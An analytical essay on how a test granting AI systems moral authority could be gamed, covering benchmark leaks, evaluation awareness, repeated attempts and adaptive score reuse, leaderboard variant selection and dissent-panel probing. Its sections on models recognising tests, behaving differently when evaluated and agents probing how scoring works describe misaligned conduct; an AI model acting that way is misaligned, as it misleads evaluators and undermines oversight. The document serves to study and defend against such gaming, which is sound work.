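There is no record of leaks from a moral agreement test, so the best evidence comes from mathematics and programming. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. In January 2025, Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. The contract had required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement.

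Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Most believed only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a discussion under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that there was a verbal agreement not to use the material in training. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

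None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But Epoch's remedy of withholding only the solutions would protect an agreement test much less well than a mathematics test, where the developer still has to solve the problems. A developer who has the moral questions can put them to several public models and train the candidate on the majority answers. Even if those answers matched the reference panel's only 95% of the time, 100 leaked questions would raise the 85% candidate's expected score to 180.

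Test questions can get into training without anyone passing them on, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, whose code many developers use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which one model had up to 15 turns per task to get another to reproduce what it had memorized. All three models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce either the original human solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's model could reproduce both the description and the solution when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI also found evidence that models succeed more often on tasks they have seen in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

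After the scored run, the evaluator of a moral test could do a similar audit by giving the candidate the first half of a question and checking whether it can complete it word for word. The evaluator could also put a unique string of characters, known as a canary, in every file of questions. Developers can filter out text that contains it, and a model that can recite it has probably trained on one of the files. Neither check would catch a developer that had rewritten the questions before training on them.

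### Models that recognise a test

A model can detect that it is being tested even if the questions are secret. This is called evaluation awareness, and it undermines the result if the model then behaves differently than it would in ordinary use.

Recent models are good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors. The study did not measure whether models consider unprompted that they might be in a test, or whether they act on it.

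Telling a model that it is being evaluated changes its behaviour in some cases but not others. In *HarvestBench* (2026), AI agents play a game in which they can run over animals or give something up to avoid them. When the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 that it was in an evaluation, without saying what they were measuring, the share of animals it killed fell from 19% to 10%. The same message made no significant difference to Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers doubt that models spared animals in the ordinary game because they suspected a test, since a model that suspects a test may not guess that it concerns animals. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that a note announcing an evaluation greatly reduced the bias.

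Other results suggest a smaller effect. Adding remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removing such remarks, has changed the models' answers slightly at most, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that measured how differently 25 models comply when they think someone is watching, and found a gap of more than 1% in only five. Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour for its Opus 4.8 model, though it considered the trend worth watching.

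These findings may understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and asking it afterwards doesn't reveal what it recognised while answering. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that claims about safety can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

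Even modest effects could matter in an agreement test. If models restrain their own values when they recognise a test, as the *Value Leakage* result suggests, six models with quite different values could look more alike in the test than in use. Because the test rewards agreement, a candidate trying to pass could also give whichever answer it expected most models to give. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

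A candidate can recognise a test without having seen the questions, because a tidy dilemma with two possible answers and an instruction to consider objections on both sides looks like a test. The evaluator could put some of the dilemmas inside ordinary work, such as a long file about a hospital's budget, and compare the results. If the candidate matched the panel on 92% of the undisguised dilemmas but 80% of similar disguised ones, the second figure would be the better guide to how it would use its authority. Redwood Research suggests deceiving an AI about some aspect of a test, if necessary by building "an entire fake world", to see whether its behaviour changes.

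The test can't be fully disguised. To measure reflective convergence, it has to make the candidate reflect at length, and a request for lengthy moral reflection is a clue that the candidate is being tested. It may be easier to make real decisions look like the test. If an AI with moral authority received real cases in the same format as the test questions, with test cases still mixed in, it would have less reason to treat the two differently.

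### Moral questions that a model hasn't already met

Every major model has been trained on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, and on decades of argument about it. Moving the dilemma to a hospital or a self-driving car changes the text but may leave the question the same. A candidate could then match the panel by repeating a familiar verdict that the reference models have also learned.

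In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that 96% of the papers use fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. They also found that 54% use artificial dilemmas, and one set contains more than 97,000 trolley problems. Three quarters of the papers compare the model's judgement with a reference answer, although reasonable people may disagree about the case.

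Nearly all the surveyed papers also give the model a case in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one supplies raw information, and only three test whether a model requests more when it needs it. An AI with moral authority would have to notice the relevant facts itself. An agreement test built from summaries would not show whether two models notice the same facts. They might agree about a 200-word summary of a care home's problems but disagree after reading the home's full records, because only one noticed that residents had stopped complaining.

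*MOREBENCH* (2025) doesn't require a single right answer. For its 1,000 cases, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, such as whether the reasoning identifies a particular consideration or explains a trade-off. Each criterion is weighted from –3 to +3. To check that the scores didn't favour one side, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The arguments for the two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a significant difference. The researchers planned to publish 500 cases and keep the rest private. But many of the scenarios come from existing collections, so keeping half the cases private probably protects the criteria better than the dilemmas.

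Scores for reasoning are still hard to interpret. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, who co-wrote the survey, points out that the best models scored around 60–70% on *MOREBENCH*, but that nobody knows how a person would score on the same task. When his group gave models the human experts' instructions and asked the models to write criteria, they scored as high as 89%. He suspects that much of the original shortfall came from ambiguous criteria and from asking people and models to do different things. In an agreement test, *MOREBENCH* is probably most useful alongside the match count, to catch a candidate that gives the panel's answers for bad reasons.

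New test cases are easier to produce than they used to be. For another project, Lazar's group generated more than 4,000 cases covering different moral concerns and areas of life, then used automated and human checks to cut them down to 1,000. A generator like this could cheaply supply new cases to replace old ones. The evaluator would have to keep the generator secret as well as the cases, since a developer with a copy could train the AI on thousands of similar cases.

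Redwood Research suggests using unpublished research to test whether AIs are ready for people to defer to them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both study risks from advanced AI, have such research on difficult conceptual questions. An evaluator could see whether an AI can reproduce those findings or improve on them. A moral test could similarly use unpublished arguments by philosophers, who would judge whether the AI had found the important objections. The philosophers' conclusions wouldn't be treated as the correct answers, but the AI couldn't simply repeat a published debate about their arguments.

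An unpublished question can still resemble published work. One of First Proof's problems was similar to one its author had already solved in print. Three of the four AI systems solved the new problem by adapting the published proof, and several of the solutions borrowed the author's phrasing without citing him. A philosopher's unpublished argument may likewise resemble something in their earlier papers, so the evaluator should search the literature before relying on the argument.

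### The public's claim to see the questions

People affected by an AI's moral decisions have a good claim to see the test questions that gave it authority, because choosing the questions is a moral choice. A test with no questions about animals or future generations could give an AI authority over both without checking how it treats either, and if the questions were secret, nobody outside would know.

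Existing tests balance secrecy and openness differently. FrontierMath has made 12 of its 338 problems public, *MOREBENCH* planned to release half its cases, and First Proof published all its problems, along with the solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs. First Proof's approach suits an agreement test best, provided that the evaluator publishes the material after the scored run and before the AI receives any authority. The public might then have 90 days to object. Before the test, the evaluator could publish the list of topics and the number of questions on each. Developers could then prepare for a topic such as promise-keeping, but that is much less of a problem than training on the actual questions.

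Publishing the questions would also help people find bad ones. Epoch's 2026 revision of FrontierMath corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and more outside readers might have found some of them sooner. But public tests can still contain bad questions. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited in the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

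Moral questions probably contain at least as many flaws, and those flaws are harder to prove without an answer key. The evaluator should therefore decide before the test what counts as a defective question and who can remove one. Suppose a candidate passes with 181 matches out of 200, and objectors then get 12 of the questions it matched on removed. It now has 169 out of 188, just under 90%, and fails. If they had removed 12 questions it hadn't matched on, it would have 181 out of 188 and pass easily. So a beneficiary with any influence over the removals could change the result after the scores were known.

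## How many times may a developer try?

Even with honest marking and secret questions, a developer can get a mediocre candidate through by trying often enough. The earlier candidate, with an 85% match rate, has an expected score of 170. Its actual score varies between sets of questions with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 5.05. For a pass mark of 180, the normal approximation uses a cut-off of 179.5 because scores are whole numbers. This is 9.5/5.05 = 1.88 standard deviations above the expected score, so the candidate passes about 3% of the time.

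Now suppose the developer submits 20 equally mediocre variants, and the evaluator gives each one 200 fresh questions. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.97²⁰, or 0.54, so at least one passes about 46% of the time. The developer can then put that variant forward for moral authority, although it is no better than the other 19.

### Dividing the permitted error

The usual correction is to set an acceptable total risk of a lucky pass and divide it among the attempts. If the total is 3% and the developer may try 20 times, each attempt gets 0.15%, and the pass mark has to rise to 186. This works even if the variants' scores are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

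The last column of the table shows what this costs a good candidate, one that matches on 92% of new questions.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of a lucky pass if the mark stays at 180 | Mark that keeps the total at about 3% or less | Chance that the good candidate reaches that mark on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 180 | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 182 | 74% |
| 5 | 14% | 184 | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 185 | 45% |
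| 20 | 46% | 186 | 35% |

The good candidate would still pass eventually if it kept trying, but every attempt uses up 200 questions, and one longer test distinguishes the candidates better with the same number of questions. With two attempts at a pass mark of 182, the mediocre candidate passes about 2.3% of the time and the good one 93%. If the evaluator puts the same 400 questions into a single test with a pass mark of 360, the mediocre candidate passes 0.3% of the time and the good one 94%.

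The correction protects only against candidates no better than the one used to calculate it. A candidate that matches on 88% of new questions reaches 186 about 2% of the time, so the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is roughly one in three. The evaluator therefore has to decide the lowest acceptable match rate before setting the pass mark.

Several developers who each try once create the same problem as one developer who tries several times. If ten developers each submit one 85% candidate at the original mark, there is a 26% chance that at least one wins moral authority by luck. The evaluator should divide the permitted error among developers as well as attempts.

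### When each score guides the next version

So far, each attempt has used new questions. If the evaluator reuses the same 200 questions and reports exact scores, a developer can do much better than retry and hope for a lucky score, even without seeing the questions.

In the version of the test with 150 easy questions and 50 hard ones, a developer could build variants that all answer the easy questions as expected. Each variant answers the hard questions arbitrarily, but always gives the same answer to the same question. The average score is 175. The developer keeps the variants that score above 175, reverses the hard answers of those that score below it, and builds a new model that gives the majority answer to each question. Each variant's score gives only slight information about the reference answers, but the information accumulates over many runs. The combined model should score about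 185 after 20 scored runs and about 194 after 100. The luckiest of 20 single variants would score only about 182, and the luckiest of 100 about 184. On new questions the combined model would fall back to 175, because it has no moral judgement.

This is a variation on an attack that *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes for machine-learning contests. Statisticians call the general problem adaptive reuse, meaning that someone chooses what to test next after seeing earlier results on the same data. The correction in the table doesn't account for this reuse when the evaluator reports exact scores, because the developer built the combined model from those scores.

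### A reusable set of hidden questions

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst check many results against one hidden set of data. In a moral test, the developer would have a set of practice questions and the evaluator would have the hidden ones. For each new version of the candidate:

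1. The evaluator calculates the match rate on the practice questions and on the hidden questions.
2. It compares the gap between the two rates with a threshold, such as four percentage points, that it has blurred with some random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the evaluator reports the practice rate, which the developer already knew. The developer learns only that the two rates are close.
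4. If the gap is above the threshold, the evaluator reports the hidden rate with more random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single hidden question can affect the answers the developer receives. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with enough hidden questions, every answer given before the budget runs out will probably be close to the true rate, however the developer chooses its next version. The number of versions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden questions, provided that few versions overfit. The proof assumes that the hidden questions are independent random draws from one population.

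They also ran a simulation in which the right answers were random, so no method could be more than 50% accurate. A simulated analyst used 10,000 hidden examples to help choose 500 variables out of 10,000, then measured accuracy on the same examples and got over 63%. When the analyst could use the hidden examples only through Thresholdout, the false gain disappeared. In a second simulation, where 20 of the variables carried information, the analyst still found a good method.

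The formal guarantee is no use for a test with 200 questions. Under the proof's formula, checking 20 versions to within five percentage points with 95% confidence would take more than four million hidden questions, even if only one correction were allowed. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings aren't intended for direct application. They used looser settings in their simulations, but still had 10,000 hidden examples.

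### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm deals with a narrower problem, which is how to keep a public ranking accurate while contestants submit again and again. It reports a new score only when a contestant has clearly improved:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say ten matches out of 200.
2. It scores each new version privately.
3. If the score beats the contestant's best reported score by more than the step, the organiser reports the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
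4. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

A developer whose first version scores 168 sees "170". If the second version scores 173, the developer sees "170" again and can't tell whether the change helped slightly or did nothing. If the third scores 182, the developer sees "180". Small lucky gains stay hidden, so the developer can't collect them as it did in the majority-vote attack.

The algorithm guarantees that the best reported score stays close to the true quality of the best version so far. The possible error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. With exact scores, the majority-vote attack makes the error grow with the square root of that number. Like Dwork and colleagues, Blum and Hardt assume that the test items are random draws from one population. The simplest version of the algorithm also assumes that each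 contestant has only one account.

In a test of the attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the scoring rule used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, soon produced badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's scores were only slightly too high. In a replay of 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own rule, so honest contestants lost little. But the Ladder also needs tens of thousands of questions to guarantee an error under ten percentage points over 20 submissions.

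### Why a pass or fail leaks less than a score

An evaluator with only 200 questions can still reveal less by announcing only "pass" or "fail". One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For the 85% candidate, an exact score gives the developer about 4.4 bits on average, while a pass or fail gives about 0.2 bits because the developer already expected to fail.

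The advantage is greater still if a pass ends the process. The developer then submits another version only after a failure, so it could fix the order of its versions beforehand, and no result along the way would change that order. The simple correction therefore works again. With a pass mark of 186, a developer that makes 20 attempts on the same 200 questions has less than a 3% chance of a lucky pass, provided that none of its versions has a true match rate above 85%.

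Dwork and colleagues prove a more general result for a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which gives only yes-or-no answers and stops after a fixed number of "yes" answers. Their upper bound on the risk of a misleading "yes" grows with the number of answer sequences the developer could have received. If the developer has heard only failures, there is one possible sequence. With exact scores, each run has 201 possible results, so two runs have 40,401 possible sequences.

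This protection fails if the evaluator reveals anything else. A remark that a candidate "came close" gives the developer a rough score, and a developer with a friend on the evaluator's staff could collect 20 such scores.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by having users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies had privately tested many variants and could choose to publish the result of only one. Meta tested 27 variants in the period before it released Llama 4.

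To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, so chance would produce a difference like this, but a developer that could hide the lower score would still benefit. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

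How much companies gained in practice is less clear. In one passage, Singh and colleagues estimate from simulations that testing ten variants adds about 100 points. In another, their simulated estimate is about 50 points from 20 variants, which is hard to reconcile with the first. LMArena rejects the 100-point claim in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. Many of the researchers who made the estimates work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

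LMArena, which runs the site, also replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by that reply because he thought it didn't address the paper's point. A company that releases its luckiest variant gets a flattering score even if that is the only score published. The site's current rules partly address this. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants privately, but a released model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release.

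An agreement test could use the same remedy. A developer could choose the best of 20 variants on one set of questions, but only that variant's score on a second, fresh set would count. If the variants were equally mediocre, the winner's expected score would drop from about 179 on the first set to 170 on the second, and its chance of passing would be 3% again.

### The evidence from Kaggle

Other evidence suggests that repeated testing often does little harm. In most Kaggle contests, competitors see their scores on one hidden set during the contest, and a second hidden set decides the final ranking. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which argues for using contests to evaluate AI, calls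 the finding deeply surprising. It also cites work showing that models trained on ImageNet, a heavily reused collection of labelled pictures, kept much the same ranking when tested on new pictures.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied a related practice, in which a program tries many settings for a model and keeps the best. In about 40% of runs, this caused the kind of overfitting the researchers measured.

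Blum and Hardt suggest that the results may be good because competitors look only for clear improvements, ignore small changes in the score, and so follow the Ladder without being told to. Kaggle's competitors have good reason to do this, because the prize depends on the second set, and fitting a model too closely to the first would hurt them.

The Kaggle result should hold for an agreement test that has thousands of questions and a final set that nobody has used. It is much less reassuring for a test that the developer passes as soon as one score reaches the threshold. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine-learning test sets usually have at least 10,000 items. A test with 200 questions would have about seven times as much random error, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Reusing a test also leads to overfitting more easily when each question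 has only two possible answers, as in the agreement test, than when it has many.

The Chatbot Arena result applies better where developers can try variants privately, choose which one to present, and benefit immediately from a high score. An agreement test without safeguards would meet all three conditions. But neither body of evidence involves moral questions, and both come from settings with much less at stake than moral authority.

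### Choosing between variants and training on the test

When variants differ in true quality, the best score reflects merit as well as luck, so choosing the top scorer isn't always cheating. Suppose 20 variants have an average true quality of 170 matches, with a standard deviation of three. The top scorer would get about 181 matches, and its true quality would be about 173. Most of its lead would be luck, but the developer would still have found a slightly better model.

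Training directly on the test is more powerful, because the developer learns from every answer, not just from a total score. It can also raise scores on questions the model has never seen. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a separate test of the same type rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Limits on attempts don't prevent this. Fresh questions of the same type don't either, just as they don't stop a candidate that has learned to imitate the reference models, so the evaluator needs a different type of test.

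Redwood Research gives similar advice to developers who want to know whether they can safely defer to an AI. They should improve the AI using tests that take few resources, and only occasionally run the more accurate tests that take more. To check for overfitting, they should use a second set of tests that is "sufficiently decorrelated" from the first, meaning that a trick that works on one set is unlikely to work on the other. Redwood also recommends methods that developers have an independent reason to expect to work, since a method supported only by a higher score is more likely to be a fluke.

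An agreement test might have a cheap set of short dilemmas from earlier years and an expensive set of long case files that people mark by hand. If a model's match rate rose from 85% to 92% on the dilemmas but stayed at 85% on the case files, the evaluator should suspect that the developer had improved the model's handling of dilemmas rather than its moral judgement.

Redwood thinks it might be reasonable, though somewhat risky, to train on every available signal, including the tests, in the final training run. Training on an agreement test would be a bad idea unless the evaluator kept a separate set of tests for the decision, because otherwise nobody could cleanly check the model before giving it authority. Redwood also assumes that developers have already dealt with AIs that scheme against them or behave differently under test. An evaluator can't assume that about a candidate that may gain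 from passing.

### What counts as an attempt?

A limit on attempts works only if it clearly defines an attempt. Any scored run counts if the developer learns the result, so a developer shouldn't be able to withdraw a candidate halfway through and call the run a rehearsal. A run that ends early should count as a failure if the developer has seen any marks or withdrew the candidate for any reason other than a technical fault. A run that crashes before anyone has seen a mark shouldn't count, but the evaluator should record it, because a developer whose runs keep crashing may be learning something from them.

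Some information reaches developers indirectly. If a partner company tests a system closely related to the candidate and shares the result, the test counts as an attempt by both companies. Practice on published questions doesn't count as an attempt, and developers should be free to do as much as they like.

### A public register of failures

The evaluator should enter each attempt in a public register before the run starts, with the date, the developer, the model's lineage and the pass mark. It should then publish the outcome whether or not the model passes. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason, because failures otherwise tend to go unpublished.

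Unreported failures can reverse what a pass implies. Suppose half of all candidates are good (92%), half are mediocre (85%), and the pass mark is 180. Good candidates pass 88% of the time and mediocre ones 3%, so the odds are about 29 to 1 that a candidate that passes on its first attempt is good. If the developer may make up to 20 attempts on fresh questions and reports only that one succeeded, those odds fall to about 2 to 1. If the register shows that four variants of the same quality failed before the fifth passed, the odds are about 145 to 1 that the model is mediocre, because a good model would hardly ever fail four times in a row.

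Singh and colleagues propose a similar rule for Chatbot Arena that would make every score permanently public, including those of private variants. They also suggest a public limit, such as three, on how many variants a company can test at once.

Publishing exact scores makes the test more open, but it also gives developers feedback they wouldn't get from a pass-or-fail result. The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by publishing exact scores only for questions it has retired. It should give no separate score for questions it wants to use again.

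### Waiting periods and fresh questions

Kaggle limits how often competitors can submit, and an agreement test could do the same by requiring, say, six months between attempts. At that rate, 20 attempts would take nine and a half years. The wait also gives the evaluator time to write new questions. But it only spreads the risk of a lucky pass over more years, so the pass mark still has to account for the number of attempts.

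Nobody knows in advance how many attempts a developer will make over 10 or 20 years. The evaluator could therefore halve the permitted error with each attempt, from 1.5% on the first to 0.75% on the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 3%. The pass mark would be 182 on the first attempt and 183 on the second, and would keep rising with further attempts.

Fresh questions after each failure guard against leaks, but they don't reduce the risk of a lucky pass. The 46% calculation already assumed fresh questions every time, so an evaluator that replaced the questions but left the mark at 180 would still face that risk.

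### Renamed and merged models

A developer with no attempts left might give its model a new name or submit it through another company. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant has. The evaluator has a fixed set of 200 questions, so it can't compensate for false identities with more data and has to prevent them instead.

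A model that descends from a failed candidate, or that learned from its outputs, should therefore inherit its count of failed attempts. If a developer merges two models, for example by averaging their weights, the merged model should inherit the attempts of both. Otherwise a developer could carry out the majority-vote attack by testing many variants under different names and submitting the combination as a new model.

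A completely new model from the same developer is a harder case, because it deserves a fair test but its developer has already learned from the earlier failures. One solution is to count attempts for the developer as well as for each model, and to set the pass mark by the higher count. If one company buys another, it would take over that company's count too.

A developer might also release a different model from the one it tested. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the Llama 4 model it had submitted was a version customised for human preference (Willison, 2025). Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, requires companies to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they plan to release, and the site removes any model that turns out to be different. In an agreement test, checking the published hash of the candidate's weights would be safer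 than relying on a written promise.

### Do limits stop developers from fixing real faults?

A developer might object that testing reveals a model's faults, and that everyone is better off if the developer fixes them and tries again. For example, a candidate might fail because it ignores people who aren't mentioned in the question. LMArena defended private testing in this way. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if such testing helps models to suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

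That defence makes more sense for Chatbot Arena than for an agreement test. Chatbot Arena is meant to measure people's preferences, so a model that suits them better has improved in the relevant sense. In an agreement test, matching the reference models is only a proxy for good moral judgement.

The objection is right that developers need detailed feedback, but they can get it without unlimited scored attempts. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends that organisers of repeated contests keep several test sets and turn the old one into a practice set after each round. An evaluator could likewise retire the questions after a failed attempt and give them to the developer for practice, along with a written account of the candidate's faults. The developer could then run the candidate on those questions as often as it wanted.

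*Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) describes a useful stage between practice and the final test. Competitors had their own training and practice data, plus a small hidden set for which they saw only a summary score. A drop in that score could be a sign of overfitting. An evaluator could offer a similar set and follow the Ladder's rule of reporting only clear improvements. None of its questions could appear in the final test, and a good score on it would give the AI system no authority.

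A developer that has fixed a fault should do well on its next official attempt. If the repair raises the match rate from 85% to 92%, the candidate's chance of passing at a mark of 183 goes from under 1% to about 65%.

That leaves a one-in-three chance that a good model fails and has to wait another six months. The delay could do harm if people make worse decisions in the meantime. A longer test would reduce the risk, and the evaluator should grant an extra attempt whenever the evaluator caused the failure, for example by wording questions badly. But if developers could retry whenever they claimed to have fixed something, they would all claim that after every failure.

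## What can a panel appointed to argue against passing achieve?

Even with secret questions and honest marking, a candidate could pass on its first attempt because it and all five reference models learned the same bad argument from the same books. The other safeguards could miss this, since each looks for a particular way of cheating. A dissent panel can attack a passing result on any ground. It could argue that the models share a verdict but not the reasons for it, that they copied their agreement from a common source, that the agreement changes when somebody tells the story differently, or that a beneficiary bought it.

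No dissent panel has yet worked on an agreement test. Researchers have studied how models' moral judgments hold up under the kind of probing a panel would do, but the evidence on appointed objectors comes from experiments with people and from the Catholic Church.

### Examining one agreed answer

Suppose one of the 200 questions concerns a woman who promised her dying brother that she would never sell the family house. Ten years later, she wants to sell it to pay for her daughter's medical treatment. The candidate and all five reference models answer that she may sell. The panel could examine that answer in six steps:

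1. Ask the same question several more times without changing it. Some answers will change by chance, and the panel needs to know how many.
2. Reword the case by changing the town, the season or the order of the sentences.
3. Change the narrator. The woman could tell the story, then her nephew, who lives in the house, then a stranger.
4. Give the models the best counterargument, perhaps that the brother gave up his own share of the house in return for the promise. Then give them a message that sounds just as forceful but contains no argument, such as a claim that leading ethicists disagree.
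5. Ask for reasons and test them. If every model cites the medical treatment, replace it with a new kitchen. A model that still says she may sell probably wasn't relying on the reason it gave.
6. Look for a competent model outside the test that disagrees, and read its argument.

If several models give their reasons in nearly the same words, the panel can search the lineage records for a common source, then look for contracts or payments that might explain it. If none of the six steps changes the answer, the panel should report that too, because such an answer deserves more confidence than one the models merely agreed on.

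### How stable are models' moral verdicts?

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tried several of these steps on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5) blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. Another model rewrote the dilemmas, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewrites judged that all of them kept the central conflict.

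| What the researchers changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| Trivial details | 7.5% |
| A sentence that encourages the model to blame or excuse the narrator | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| Where the instructions appear in the input | 22.5% |
| Whether the explanation comes before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

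Trivial edits made no more difference than asking the same question again, but a new point of view changed almost a quarter of the verdicts. That figure is less reliable than the others because an AI classifier had to turn free-form advice into verdicts, a task on which even human annotators often disagreed.

Agreement between the models hid much of this instability. Rewriting the dilemmas changed 12.4% of verdicts but raised the average agreement between pairs of models by 0.6 percentage points. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the same three models blamed him. An agreement test would have recorded three matching answers both times, so a dissent panel has to compare each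 model's verdicts across versions to detect the reversal.

Some of these changes may be reasonable. Retelling a story in the third person can change a reader's impression of what someone intended, and the researchers acknowledge that their rewrites may have done so. Using five possible verdicts also makes the models look less stable than a two-answer test would, since 42% of the changes did not affect whether the models blamed the narrator. Results from quarrels on Reddit may be a poor guide to decisions about hospitals or wars.

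The study also suggests which questions a panel should examine. The researchers searched three models' reasoning for places where they rechecked a conclusion. The models agreed 24.6% of the time on dilemmas with a lot of rechecking and 81.7% of the time on dilemmas with little. Rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement, because ambiguous cases would produce both. But if the candidate's reasoning on the house question goes back and forth several times before it reaches the same answer as everyone else, that question is worth examining.

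The panel also has to guard against finding faults by chance. Suppose it tries six versions of a question on each of the five reference models, and models change 8% of their answers whenever anyone asks again. Two or three of the 30 answers would then typically change by chance, and six or more would change only about 3% of the time. If the panel used six changes as its threshold for calling an answer fragile, it would find about six "fragile" answers among 200 questions even if rewording had no effect. Publishing only those six would be as misleading as a developer publishing only its luckiest variant. The panel should register its probes in advance and report all the results.

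### Do models yield to arguments or to pressure?

The counterargument in the fourth step is harder to interpret, because a good model should change its answer when given a good argument. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* measured how nine models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, respond to pressure that contains no argument. It used 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions with two options each, and added a note claiming that leading experts, or nearly everyone, had chosen one of the options. The note sometimes supported the answer that the benchmark labels correct and sometimes the other one.

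On factual questions, the strongest notes corrected 40.2% of the wrong answers and spoiled 31.8% of the right ones, so the models were somewhat more likely to change an answer when the change was an improvement. On moral questions, the notes "corrected" 36.8% of the answers and "spoiled" 37.1%. Asking the models to reason first raised both moral figures to about 51%. Telling them to resist outside opinion cut the figures to 17% and 16%, which reduced helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

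The researchers conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad, but their data give only weak support for this. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral labels 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would give. If the labels have so little connection with the models' initial answers, notes pointing towards a label and notes pointing away from it should work about equally well, whether or not the models have good judgement. GPT-4o matched only 48.6%, far below the rate at which the frontier models in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* matched human majorities on similar topics. That gap suggests a problem with the questions or their format.

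The amount of yielding doesn't depend on the labels, though. More than a third of the moral answers changed in response to a note with no argument in it. Initial agreement gave little protection, since the notes still changed about a third of the answers on moral questions where at least seven of the nine models had started with the same answer. The researchers also examined 500 cases in which a model had reasoned and then given in to a misleading note. In about 82% of the moral cases, the model had worked the note's claim into its reasoning, so someone who read only that reasoning could mistake giving in for reflection.

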